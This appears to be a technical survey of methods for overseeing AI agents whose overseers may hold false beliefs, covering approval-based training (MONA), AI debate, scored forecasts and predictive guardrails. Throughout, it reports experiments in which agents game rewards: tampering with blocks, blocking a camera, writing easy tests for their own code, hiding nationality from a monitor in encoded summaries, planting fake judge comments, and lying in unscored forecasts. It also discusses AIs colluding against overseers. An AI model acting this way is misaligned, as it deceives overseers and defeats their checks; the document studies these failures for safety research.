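|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Rewards, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that it could not tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came before decoupling. The approval agents learned from one step at a time, so they had no reason to seek out the blocks, but they tampered when they came across one. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of the agent that could gain nothing from tampering and presumably disturbed the blocks by accident.

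The detector had caught every case of tampering by a separate agent. But the agent trained against it eventually learned to move the blocks in a way the detector missed, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Uesato and colleagues suggest that developers could instead use a detector to decide whether to release an agent.

The simulated overseer was a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment did not test what happens when an overseer's forecasts are wrong. Decoupling leaves the overseer's rating unchanged, including any error in it, so plan B would still be rated 4.9. Decoupling may even make forecasting harder, because the overseer has to judge actions that the agent did not take and never sees what they would have led to.

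### MONA's objective

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) developed the approval idea into a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and tested it on language models. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes two or more steps that together earn a high reward for something the designer does not want, though no single step would be enough.

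In state s_t, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a_t that maximizes

r(s_t, a_t) + E[γ r(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + γ² r(s_{t+2}, a_{t+2}) + …].

MONA favours the action that maximizes

r_I(s_t, a_t) + r_A(s_t, a_t),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful.

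Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, as does the impossibility theorem for eliciting knowledge, to prove which variables an agent has an incentive to control. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it could get more reward by controlling that variable directly. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has control incentives over every later state and reward. Under MONA, it has them only over the state that the action directly produces and the two parts of that action's reward. Training with MONA therefore gives the agent no reason to set up a trick that would increase later rewards.

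One of those two parts is the approval itself. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate the source of the approval, for example by making a human rater think the action will turn out well, which is an incentive to exploit the overseer's world model. MONA shortens the period over which training gives credit for rewards, but r_A can still contain the overseer's forecast of years ahead, so the limits set by the safe horizon still apply to that forecast. At the reservoir, adopting plan B is a single step with an approval of 4.9, so training would favour it.

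A second theorem also depends on correct forecasts, which the misinformed overseer does not have. Under this theorem, if the approval equals the true future reward that an expert would earn, MONA produces a policy that earns at least as much as the expert's.

The theorem on incentives also does not cover goals that an agent learned elsewhere, such as in earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2020 critique by Richard Ngo, who doubted that short-sighted training prevents long-term planning. To predict what a far-sighted overseer will approve of, an agent may have to think far ahead itself.

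### Three experiments

The experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both. The methods differed only in whether later rewards counted toward earlier actions.

In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests on validity and correctness, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was mainly the share of the agent's own tests that it passed. The test score counted a tenth as much as the program score.

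Suppose easy tests and thorough tests each earn 0.1, but easy tests lead to a program score of 1 and thorough tests to a score of 0.6. Ordinary training counts both rewards, so the easy tests earn 1.1 in total and the thorough tests earn 0.7. Under MONA, writing either set earns 0.1, so the agent has no reason to weaken its tests, but also no reason to make them thorough.

Over ten training runs per method, ordinary training produced agents that wrote easy tests and poor programs. They scored higher than the MONA agents on their own tests but lower on a separate set of high-quality ones. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, which may have affected what it learned.

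In the second experiment, the same model summarized a loan application and then made a decision from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

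Agents trained in the ordinary way scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. They had learned to encode nationality in their summaries in a way the monitor did not recognize. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, these agents' scores fell sharply. MONA agents scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect their scores. The results were consistent across five runs per method.

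The third experiment used a four-by-four grid where an agent pushed boxes into a hole. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, but the agent received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed in. A camera normally ended the episode when it detected the first box going in. An agent that blocked the camera with one box could score twice.

With a neural network, ordinary training led to camera-blocking in two of three runs, and the agent in the third never discovered the trick. MONA agents learned to push in one box. When the researchers started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera, it unlearned the habit about as quickly as a new agent learned the task. MONA can therefore remove camera-blocking as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

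### Noisy forecasts

Farquhar and colleagues derived the approval in the grid from the values of an ideal policy, so it began as a perfect forecast. When they added random errors to the approval, agents that looked one step ahead failed at the task more often. Letting the agents look several steps ahead made up for this, and even with large errors, there was some planning horizon at which they performed well without blocking the camera.

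Agents with no approval needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but they blocked the camera less than agents with very noisy approval, so a bad enough forecast was worse for safety than no forecast.

Random errors are an easier test than the misinformed overseer, because they do not favour risky plans as a group. None of the three experiments used a human overseer with a consistent false belief about consequences.

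### Approval that depends on outcomes

Approval can also be based on the observed result of carrying out the next step, which seems better. In a variant of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the result of that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent could no longer coordinate with its later self, but it learned to influence the fixed copy, and the decisions again depended on nationality.

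Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways to construct approval from safest to least safe.

| Where the approval comes from | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | They reject plans that they could not carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Their forecast may be wrong |
| A stronger predictor, such as a research team or a betting market on the result, makes the forecast | It may foresee a high reward without revealing that a trick would earn it |
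| The overseer finishes the task in an accurate simulator or in reality | The agent may nudge them into completing a trick |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The incentives are close to those of ordinary training |
| The agent finishes the task in reality and its final reward becomes the approval | This is the same as ordinary training |

They expect the second to be right in many cases. The ranking is about multi-step reward hacking, and an overseer worried about their own false beliefs might order it differently. A research team or an accurate simulator might correct the 0.1% flood risk, but the overseer's own predictions, in the top two rows, would repeat the error.

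*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026), an independent extension of the grid experiment, began to test the effect of how approval is constructed. Heath trained two simple classifiers, one to estimate the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour and the other to estimate the probability that it would lead to camera-blocking. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

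| Training | Intended behaviour | Camera-blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with exact approval | 99.9% | 0% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 11.9% | 0% |

The first two rows come from the original project's released results, which Heath checked but did not reproduce from scratch. The learned-approval agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had a single run. Heath points out that an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, so the 0% is weak evidence of safety.

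The classifiers also needed examples labelled as camera-blocking. MONA is meant to help overseers who cannot recognize a trick, and they have no such labels. Heath left approval based on simulated outcomes to future work, so the lower half of Farquhar and colleagues' list has not been tested in the grid.

### The dispute over hindsight feedback

*RLHS* argues for the opposite choice, relieving evaluators of what it calls "the burden of foresight". Chatbots in that paper learned to make false claims when trained on immediate ratings. Farquhar and colleagues class this as single-step reward hacking, which MONA does not prevent. They would rather address it by other means, such as giving the overseer better help, because they expect it to be easier to catch than tricks spread over many steps.

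The defence of hindsight depends on the evaluator receiving a roughly accurate report that the agent cannot influence, and on the evaluator scoring the reported outcome correctly. In the loan variant, the scoring was wrong. The fixed copy's decisions did earn the reward, but the designers did not want decisions based on nationality. In the online shop, by contrast, checking that a television had the required resolution was a sound test of whether the customer had bought the right one.

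*RLHS* tries to keep the conversation from distorting the simulated outcome, but the conversation must still affect what the simulated customer does, because good advice works by changing what people do. With a sound outcome measure, an agent can earn more reward only by steering the customer towards better purchases, but if the measure is flawed, the agent can learn to steer the customer towards whatever the measure overrates, as it did with the fixed copy in the loan task.

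MONA's defenders assume that an overseer can judge one step well enough to be useful, and that a single bad step does limited damage. The method also requires each step to look worth taking before anyone knows how the whole plan turns out. If the overseer instead rates every step after watching the full sequence, the agent again has an incentive to use multi-step tricks, because all the steps that led to a falsely impressive ending will receive high ratings.

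Hindsight is therefore likely to work better on short tasks, such as product advice, where people can check the outcome and the agent cannot alter it. Foresight is likely to work better on long tasks where people can follow each step but the agent could interfere with the final measurement, such as when it writes the tests for its own program.

At the reservoir, learning from real results would mean letting the valley flood. Neither choice helps until someone with a better estimate of the flood risk corrects the overseer's forecast or the simulator.

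### Choosing the size of a step

MONA protects only against tricks that need more than one step, so its value depends on what counts as a step. A step might be one mouse click, one reply in a conversation or one complete plan. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately. The step must also be safely smaller than any that could do unacceptable damage by itself, which may severely limit step size for a very capable agent.

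With smaller steps, the overseer has to rate more of them, and each may be harder to connect with the final result. For example, a robot's overseer can judge the instruction "go to the loading bay" more easily than a command to one motor. But a single high-level instruction can set off a long series of movements, and the agent could hide a trick among them.

Developers can also train the agent on rewards from the next few steps and use approval for everything after that. In the grid, longer horizons usually improved performance but made camera-blocking more common. When the researchers changed the task so that blocking the camera took more boxes, agents could look further ahead without learning to block it. Nobody knows in advance how many steps a real exploit will take, so Farquhar and colleagues advise guessing cautiously.

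An agent that plans further ahead does not always earn more reward. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the choice that looks better over two steps leads to a large loss on the third.

### Good plans that the overseer cannot foresee

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played move 37 in a game against the champion Lee Sedol, and top players first thought it was a blunder. They understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer who rated moves by their expected consequences would have given it a low rating, and an agent trained on those ratings would probably never have learned to play it.

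Rewarding outcomes was safe in Go because the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward may be wrong, a baffling move that scores well could be a real discovery or could exploit an error in the reward, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. MONA discourages both kinds of move, so it can also prevent good plans. Suppose a third reservoir plan is worth 8 but the overseer expects −2 from it. The agent submits a plan that looks better to the overseer, and nobody notices that the valley has lost the benefit of the third plan.

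An agent trained this way can still do more than its overseer could. People can often recognize a good plan that they could not have devised, and an agent can carry out plans faster and on a larger scale than they could. But Farquhar and colleagues expect agents trained with MONA to earn less measured reward than agents trained in the ordinary way. In 2025 they advised developers not to use it yet, because the systems of the time were weak enough for people to detect and correct most reward hacking. They proposed it for agents whose strategies people can no longer evaluate, and for special cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

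An agent could recover some of the lost plans by explaining them before the overseer rates them. A good explanation of move 37 might have shown an expert why it would work. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations can make single-step reward hacking more likely, since the agent then earns approval for being persuasive. An agent could use an explanation to correct the overseer's estimate of the third plan, or to strengthen the overseer's false belief about plan B.

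## Using debate and scored forecasts to correct the overseer's model

An overseer may be unable to tell whether an agent's explanation is correcting a false belief or strengthening it. In that case, the overseer could ask a second AI system to argue against the agent. The overseer could also record AI systems' predictions and reward the systems that prove accurate. How much either method can achieve depends partly on how hard it is for the overseer to evaluate a plan they could not have made.

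### Is a plan easier to evaluate than to make?

*AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that people can't tell whether an advanced system's output will have good consequences by inspecting it. Such a system considers options that people would not think of, and its output affects the world through processes that people only partly understand. If a plan achieves something that people could not, it probably relies on a fact they don't know, so they can't work out everything the plan will do. Yudkowsky compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who would not see from it why the air comes out cold.

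Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this is "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He thinks checking a result is much easier than producing it in virtually every area of research and development, and he expects AI systems to become useful at finding problems in proposed ideas. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* likewise argues that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, including in AI alignment research.

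Engineers can often check a result by trying it out. The person from the thirteenth century could feel the cold air once the air conditioner was on, without understanding refrigeration. But trying out plan B at the reservoir means risking the flood, so people have to evaluate it beforehand by estimating the flood risk, which is also the hard part of making a good plan. Christiano's point is therefore strongest for things like proofs and programs, which people can check or test safely, and Yudkowsky's is strongest for plans whose effects are delayed and irreversible.

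Experience from research may also be too reassuring because most of it comes from proposals by people who were trying to get the right answer. An agent that searches for whatever the overseer will approve tends to find plans that the overseer misjudges. Christiano's diamond vault example involves plans that people can't evaluate from the predicted footage, and he writes that easy verification is not part of his "central alignment hopes".

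However, Yudkowsky sets a demanding standard, which is to understand all the effects of a plan before carrying it out. The misinformed overseer only needs to learn that plan B's flood risk is 10%, not 0.1%. They might learn this from the right evidence without understanding the rest of the plan, and debate is meant to give an AI system a reason to present that evidence.

### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI agents on the following game:

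1. Two agents receive a question, such as which action to take.
2. Each agent states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge decides which agent said the most useful true thing.
5. That agent wins, and the other loses by the same amount.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, an agent that lies gives its opponent an easy way to win, so training should favour honesty. After training, developers can use an agent's answers without running a debate each time.

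In one example, two agents debate where a traveller should go on holiday. The first suggests Alaska and the second suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one line of argument, not every fact about both places, but each agent has an incentive to choose the line that most damages its opponent.

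Debate works especially well in mathematics. Suppose an agent says how many primes are below a million, and the judge can't count them all. The agent must also say how many are below 500,000. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half of the range must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. They then repeat the process on that half. After about 20 halvings, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, a large class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but that might take astronomically long to solve directly.

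Yudkowsky has a separate objection to any scheme that sets AI systems against each other. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to reason about each other's code and cooperate against their overseers. Debate doesn't reward an agent for losing on purpose, but that may not prevent such cooperation if both agents care about something other than winning debates.

### A debate about the flood risk

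Suppose the misinformed overseer judges a debate about plan B, which keeps the reservoir unusually full in spring. One agent puts the flood risk at 0.1%, because weather forecasters give two days' warning of a heavy storm and the operators can lower the water in that time. Its opponent says that lowering the water takes five days, and cites the record of last year's release. It also cites the storm record, in which heavy enough storms came in 5 of the past 50 springs, and so puts the risk at about 10%. The overseer reads both records, finds that the opponent is right, and corrects their belief without having to model the river.

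This debate ended well because records of past events, which neither agent could alter, settled it. Irving and colleagues similarly note that nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin flip if the coin is never revealed. Next spring's weather can't be revealed during the debate because it hasn't happened yet. The first agent could reply that a new forest upstream now slows the runoff, so the old storms are a poor guide. If the opponent disagrees, no record will settle the matter before the overseer has to decide. The overseer then has to judge which claim is more plausible using the same world model that produced the 0.1%.

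Irving and colleagues also worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. An honest agent may need a premise that both agents accept but the judge does not. The researchers suggest several remedies, including training judges and taking a majority vote.

The halving method can check a long simulation if each step has only one possible result, but a river simulation includes random weather. A dishonest agent could present a simulated month in which every day is dry. If each day has a 70% chance of being dry, regardless of the days before, no single dry day looks suspicious, but the chance of 30 in a row is about 1 in 44,000. The opponent could point to the monthly rainfall here, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such a sign always exists. They left open how to debate a simulation that involves chance.

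In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) doubt that computing power is the right thing to focus on. They think an AI system's advantage over people is more likely to come from facts it has learned about the world. In their model, the debaters don't know the correct answers or exactly what will persuade the judge, and they have to learn from the verdicts.

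In this model, each wrong verdict can cause many mistakes. For any constant d above 1, there are problems on which a learner can make only d mistakes if the judge is always right, but makes on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge gives k wrong verdicts. With d = 20 and ten wrong verdicts, that is roughly 200 mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, good methods make roughly one extra mistake per wrong label when there are many wrong labels. The result applies to the worst problems, not typical ones, but it suggests that a judge who is nearly always right could still train a poor agent.

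### Flaws that nobody can find

An honest debater can also lose because it can't find the error in its opponent's argument. This happened in debates between people, and Barnes and Christiano call it the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many smaller claims, so that both sides know one of them must be wrong but neither can tell which.

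*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors can be too hard for any existing computer. A dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains one. The honest debater has to guess which range to challenge and will probably guess wrong.

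A forecast can hide an error in the same way. An agent might support the 0.1% flood risk using a model with 1,000 small assumptions. Its opponent may know from past floods that the estimate is too low without knowing which assumption is wrong. If the judge let the opponent win just by claiming that an error exists, the opponent could defeat honest arguments too.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution lets the opponent express doubt without locating the flaw. One agent, the prover, divides its claim into a few smaller claims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives each of them a probability of being true. The prover then picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. The prover earns a reward only if it is right about the direction of the error. The rules check the estimator's probabilities against its earlier ones and, in the last round,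 against a human's judgement.

Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither agent knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover uses the same trick on that claim, the next error is 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little from a flaw that neither agent can find.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can, on average, compete with any dishonest prover without vastly more computing power. But the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. That factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten, so each round can include only a few claims.

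An honest prover needs a stable argument, meaning one where small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε chance of being wrong, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of these positive studies would have to be wrong to erase the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion requires ten claims to all be true, ρ is 10. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. For five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when ρ is 10.

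The method rejects a true claim if the prover has only unstable arguments for it. This is usually safer than accepting a false claim, but it could rule out some good plans. For example, the prover's argument that a dam is safe is unstable if the dam's safety depends on ten safeguards all working. Several spare spillways would make the argument more stable.

The theorem also treats the human's final judgements as the truth. If the overseer is certain that heavy storms can't happen, the method rewards the prover for agreeing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues name systematic human error as a problem for future work. Their July 2026 revision corrects an error that their definition of stability had caused in the original theorem.

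### True evidence that an agent chooses for its effect

A debate can reach the right verdict and still mislead the overseer about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and an agent can win by saying so, but it can also choose true evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge never asked about the cause, but might then be too ready to approve a later plan that blames the maintenance crew.

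Holland and colleagues analyse a version of debate in which an agent reports a probability at each of T steps and an opponent can challenge reports that look wrong. The agent shifts every report up or down by a small amount Δ, depending on what it wants to convey. If Δ is small enough, the shifts barely affect the agent's chance of winning. But the information they convey grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, up to a limit, so many small shifts can add up to a clear signal.

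The agent's safe range is narrow, since Δ has to be below 1/2,400 even for the least sensitive computations the theorem covers. Δ²T then reaches 1 only after about 6 million steps, so we can infer little from the theorem about a debate of six short statements. The theorem also measures how much information the agent conveys, not whether a person would draw a false conclusion. People who choose what to mention in ordinary conversation may have much more room to mislead than this model allows.

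As a partial remedy, the opponent could challenge a consistent drift over the last W steps as well as single errors. This catches shifts larger than about 1/(d√W), where d depends on how sensitive the computation is. Checking 100 steps together therefore detects shifts a tenth the size of those detectable from a single step, but the judge has to do more work. The check also requires reliable answers to compare the reports with, which an overseer with a false world model may not have.

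### Experiments with judges who start out wrong

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can correct false beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology. For each pair, one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another argued for the false one. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. Each of the 507 human participants took part in only one condition. About half began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed.

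For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements. The table also includes AI judges, some of which the researchers instructed to hold a false belief. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people | Debate, then a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
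| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told to hold a false belief | Debate | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, told to hold a false belief | Debate | 3.5% | 20.2% |

Debate helped the human judges, but over 40% of them were still wrong afterwards. Fewer than half had been right before the debate, so part of the improvement could come from people abandoning a false belief and then guessing. Judges who were more confident after the debate were more often right. Across the debate and discussion groups, 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were correct, compared with 61% overall. An overseer could act only on confident verdicts, but in this study it would have had to set aside nearly three quarters of all verdicts.

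Letting people discuss a debate afterwards made no significant difference. In panels of copies of one AI model, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. Adding more judges helps little if they share the same mistakes.

### Training an agent against a critic

Debate is meant to shape what agents learn, so testing only the judges leaves part of the proposal untested. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each answer was right, and the agent's reward depended on the judge's verdicts. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

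When the agent trained alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. It learned to add comments that appeared to come from the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included them. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which earned a reward for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the agent that trained alone, and stayed near that level. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

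The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words mostly prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and accused the agent of mistakes it hadn't made. Giving the agent a chance to reply kept the judge's verdicts more accurate.

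In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. The critic improved only slowly, although another test showed that the model could learn to recognize correct solutions. An AI system may therefore know the right answer and still struggle to convince an overseer who holds a false belief.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared debate against using a single adviser and against showing the judge only the answer. According to Kenton and colleagues, the paper found that debate without further training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper also describes 2025 research on four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system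 became stronger.

Earlier experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had two programs argue over which digit an image showed, while the judge saw only six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% with pixels chosen by an honest program and a lying one. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance, accuracy fell to 74.4%. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people debated questions about a text that the judge could read only in part, and judges gave probabilities so they could express doubt. Carro and colleagues report that debate worked better than a single adviser in that study, but that later tests without hidden information gave mixed results.

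None of the judges in these experiments had to forecast the consequences of an action. The experiments used maths problems, images, reading questions and facts that researchers already knew. Barnes and Christiano's debates came a little closer because many were about surprising physics questions, but those had known answers too. In a better test, people would debate what a real decision will lead to, and researchers would record the judge's probability and wait for the result.

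### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Waiting for the result also lets the overseer reward AI systems directly for accurate forecasts. A scoring rule, such as the Brier score, turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. If p is the forecast probability of a flood and x is 1 if the flood happens and 0 if it doesn't, the Brier score is (p − x)², and lower is better.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q, their expected score is

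q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when p = q. Suppose one AI system gives plan B a 10% flood risk and another gives it 0.1%. If the true risk were 10% and the overseer ran the plan many times, the first system's score would average 0.090 and the second's 0.0998. The overseer could then see which system to trust without understanding how either made its forecast.

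But the less accurate system can score better over a short record. Plan B has a 35% chance of causing no flood in ten runs, and in that case the system that forecast 0.1% gets the better score. Comparing forecasts of rarer disasters requires much longer records. A good score also doesn't show how well a system will forecast unfamiliar plans, and a system that can affect the outcome may improve its score by making its forecast come true.

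### Forecasts about actions that nobody takes

When an overseer wants forecasts for several plans but will carry out only one, nobody can score the forecasts for the others, because nobody sees what those plans would have caused.

This can give a forecaster a reason to lie. Suppose there are two ways to repair a jammed spillway gate, one that works half the time and one that works one time in ten. The overseer asks an AI system for both probabilities and chooses the repair that looks better. If the system is honest, the overseer chooses the first repair and the system's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the system says that the first repair never works, the overseer chooses the second, and the system's honest forecast of 10% has an expected score of 0.09. Lower Brier scores are better, so the lie improves the system's score, and the overseer doesn't discover it because the first repair is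 never tried.

Yiling Chen and colleagues proved in 2011 that a scoring rule can guarantee honest forecasts for every action only if every action has some chance of being chosen. The overseer collects the forecasts, picks an action at random, and divides its forecast's score by the probability of picking that action. If a(i) is the probability of choosing action i and S(i) is the expected score for its forecast, the total expected score is

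Σ a(i) × S(i)/a(i) = Σ S(i).

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster can't gain by influencing which action the overseer chooses. The overseer can still give most of the probability to the action that looks best.

This would be reasonable for the gate repairs. At the reservoir, choosing plan B one time in 1,000 would cause a flood about once in 10,000 decisions. No overseer should deliberately take an action that might kill millions of people just to give a forecaster a reason to report honestly. Making the probability tiny doesn't solve the problem. If the chance is one in a billion, the rule multiplies the score by a billion when the overseer takes the action, but an AI system's training would almost certainly end before that happened.

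The overseer could instead give the system a share of whatever value the chosen plan produces. A system that wants the largest reward would then recommend the plan it believes is best, without any random choices. But this is hindsight feedback again, so the system could also gain by disabling the gauge that reports floods. It would also have no particular reason to forecast accurately for the plans it didn't recommend.

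### How well AI systems forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with people in ForecastBench, a test of questions about future events. In October 2025 it reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The best AI model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Both scores are adjusted for question difficulty, and a forecast of 50% on every question would score 0.25 before that adjustment. The institute extended the trend and estimated that AI models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a margin of error of more than a year.

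Much stronger models have appeared since then, so these scores probably understate what current systems can do. An AI system that matched the superforecasters could usefully advise an overseer who has a false belief about storms or river levels. But most questions in such tests are about events the forecaster does not influence, such as elections and prices. A good record on them is weaker evidence that the forecaster can predict the results of a plan an agent has just invented, especially if the agent chose the plan because that same forecaster rated it highly.

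## Checking actions with a world model before they are taken

Developers can also use a predictive guardrail, which checks each action before the agent takes it. The agent proposes an action, a separate AI model predicts its consequences, and a rule either allows the action or returns it for revision. At the reservoir, a guardrail that estimated plan B's flood risk at 10% would return the plan regardless of the overseer's estimate, but one that made the same 0.1% estimate as the overseer would allow it.

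### A guardrail for agents that use computers

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a predictive guardrail for agents that operate ordinary computer programs. Most earlier guardrails check only whether an action looks harmful at the moment, so they can miss harm that appears later. For example, an agent setting up a Python project might change the version of Python that the operating system relies on. This looks like a harmless upgrade and gets the project's code running, but it breaks other programs, and the user may have to reinstall the system. Similarly, if an agent deletes log files, nobody can audit the system afterwards.

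SafePred checks a proposed action as follows:

1. A language model receives the current screen, the proposed action, the task, a list of safety rules, the agent's plan and its recent steps.
2. It predicts in words what the screen will show next and how the action will affect the rest of the task, for instance by creating an obstacle that nobody can undo.
3. It lists the rules that these consequences would break, and a formula turns the list into a risk score.
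4. If the score is no higher than a set threshold, the agent may take the action. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes something else, up to a maximum number of attempts.

The long-term forecast is a single judgement about the task. The model doesn't simulate the steps in between, because Chen and colleagues consider such simulations unreliable when the environment can change or an attacker can interfere.

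SafePred was tested on OS-Harm, which consists of tasks in desktop programs, and WASP, which consists of web tasks containing text planted to hijack the agent. HarmonyGuard, an earlier guardrail, judges actions by the current state alone.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
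| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

There is less evidence about delayed harm than the table suggests, because Chen and colleagues class all the WASP attacks as short-term risks. The published percentages imply that 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks involved long-term risks. The agent followed the rules in 41 of these with no guardrail, in 41 with HarmonyGuard and in all 44 with SafePred, so SafePred's advantage is only three tasks. The totals also imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 tasks with SafePred and 10 without it, although the paper gives a success rate of 35% for these tasks.

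### Advice and binding checks

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the predictions themselves contribute. They ran the same agents without predictions and in two settings with a world model. In the advisory setting, an agent could consult the world model and ignore its predictions. In the binding setting, eligible actions had to pass the check, and the agent had to revise any that failed. The world model was normally a second copy of the agent's language model.

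The agents worked on simulated household chores and on digital workflows with rules about which tools and information they could use. The table gives the scores for the digital workflows, from 0 to 100. A higher safety score means fewer or less serious violations.

| Agent | Safety: no prediction | Safety: advisory | Safety: binding | Completion: no prediction | Completion: advisory | Completion: binding |
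|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

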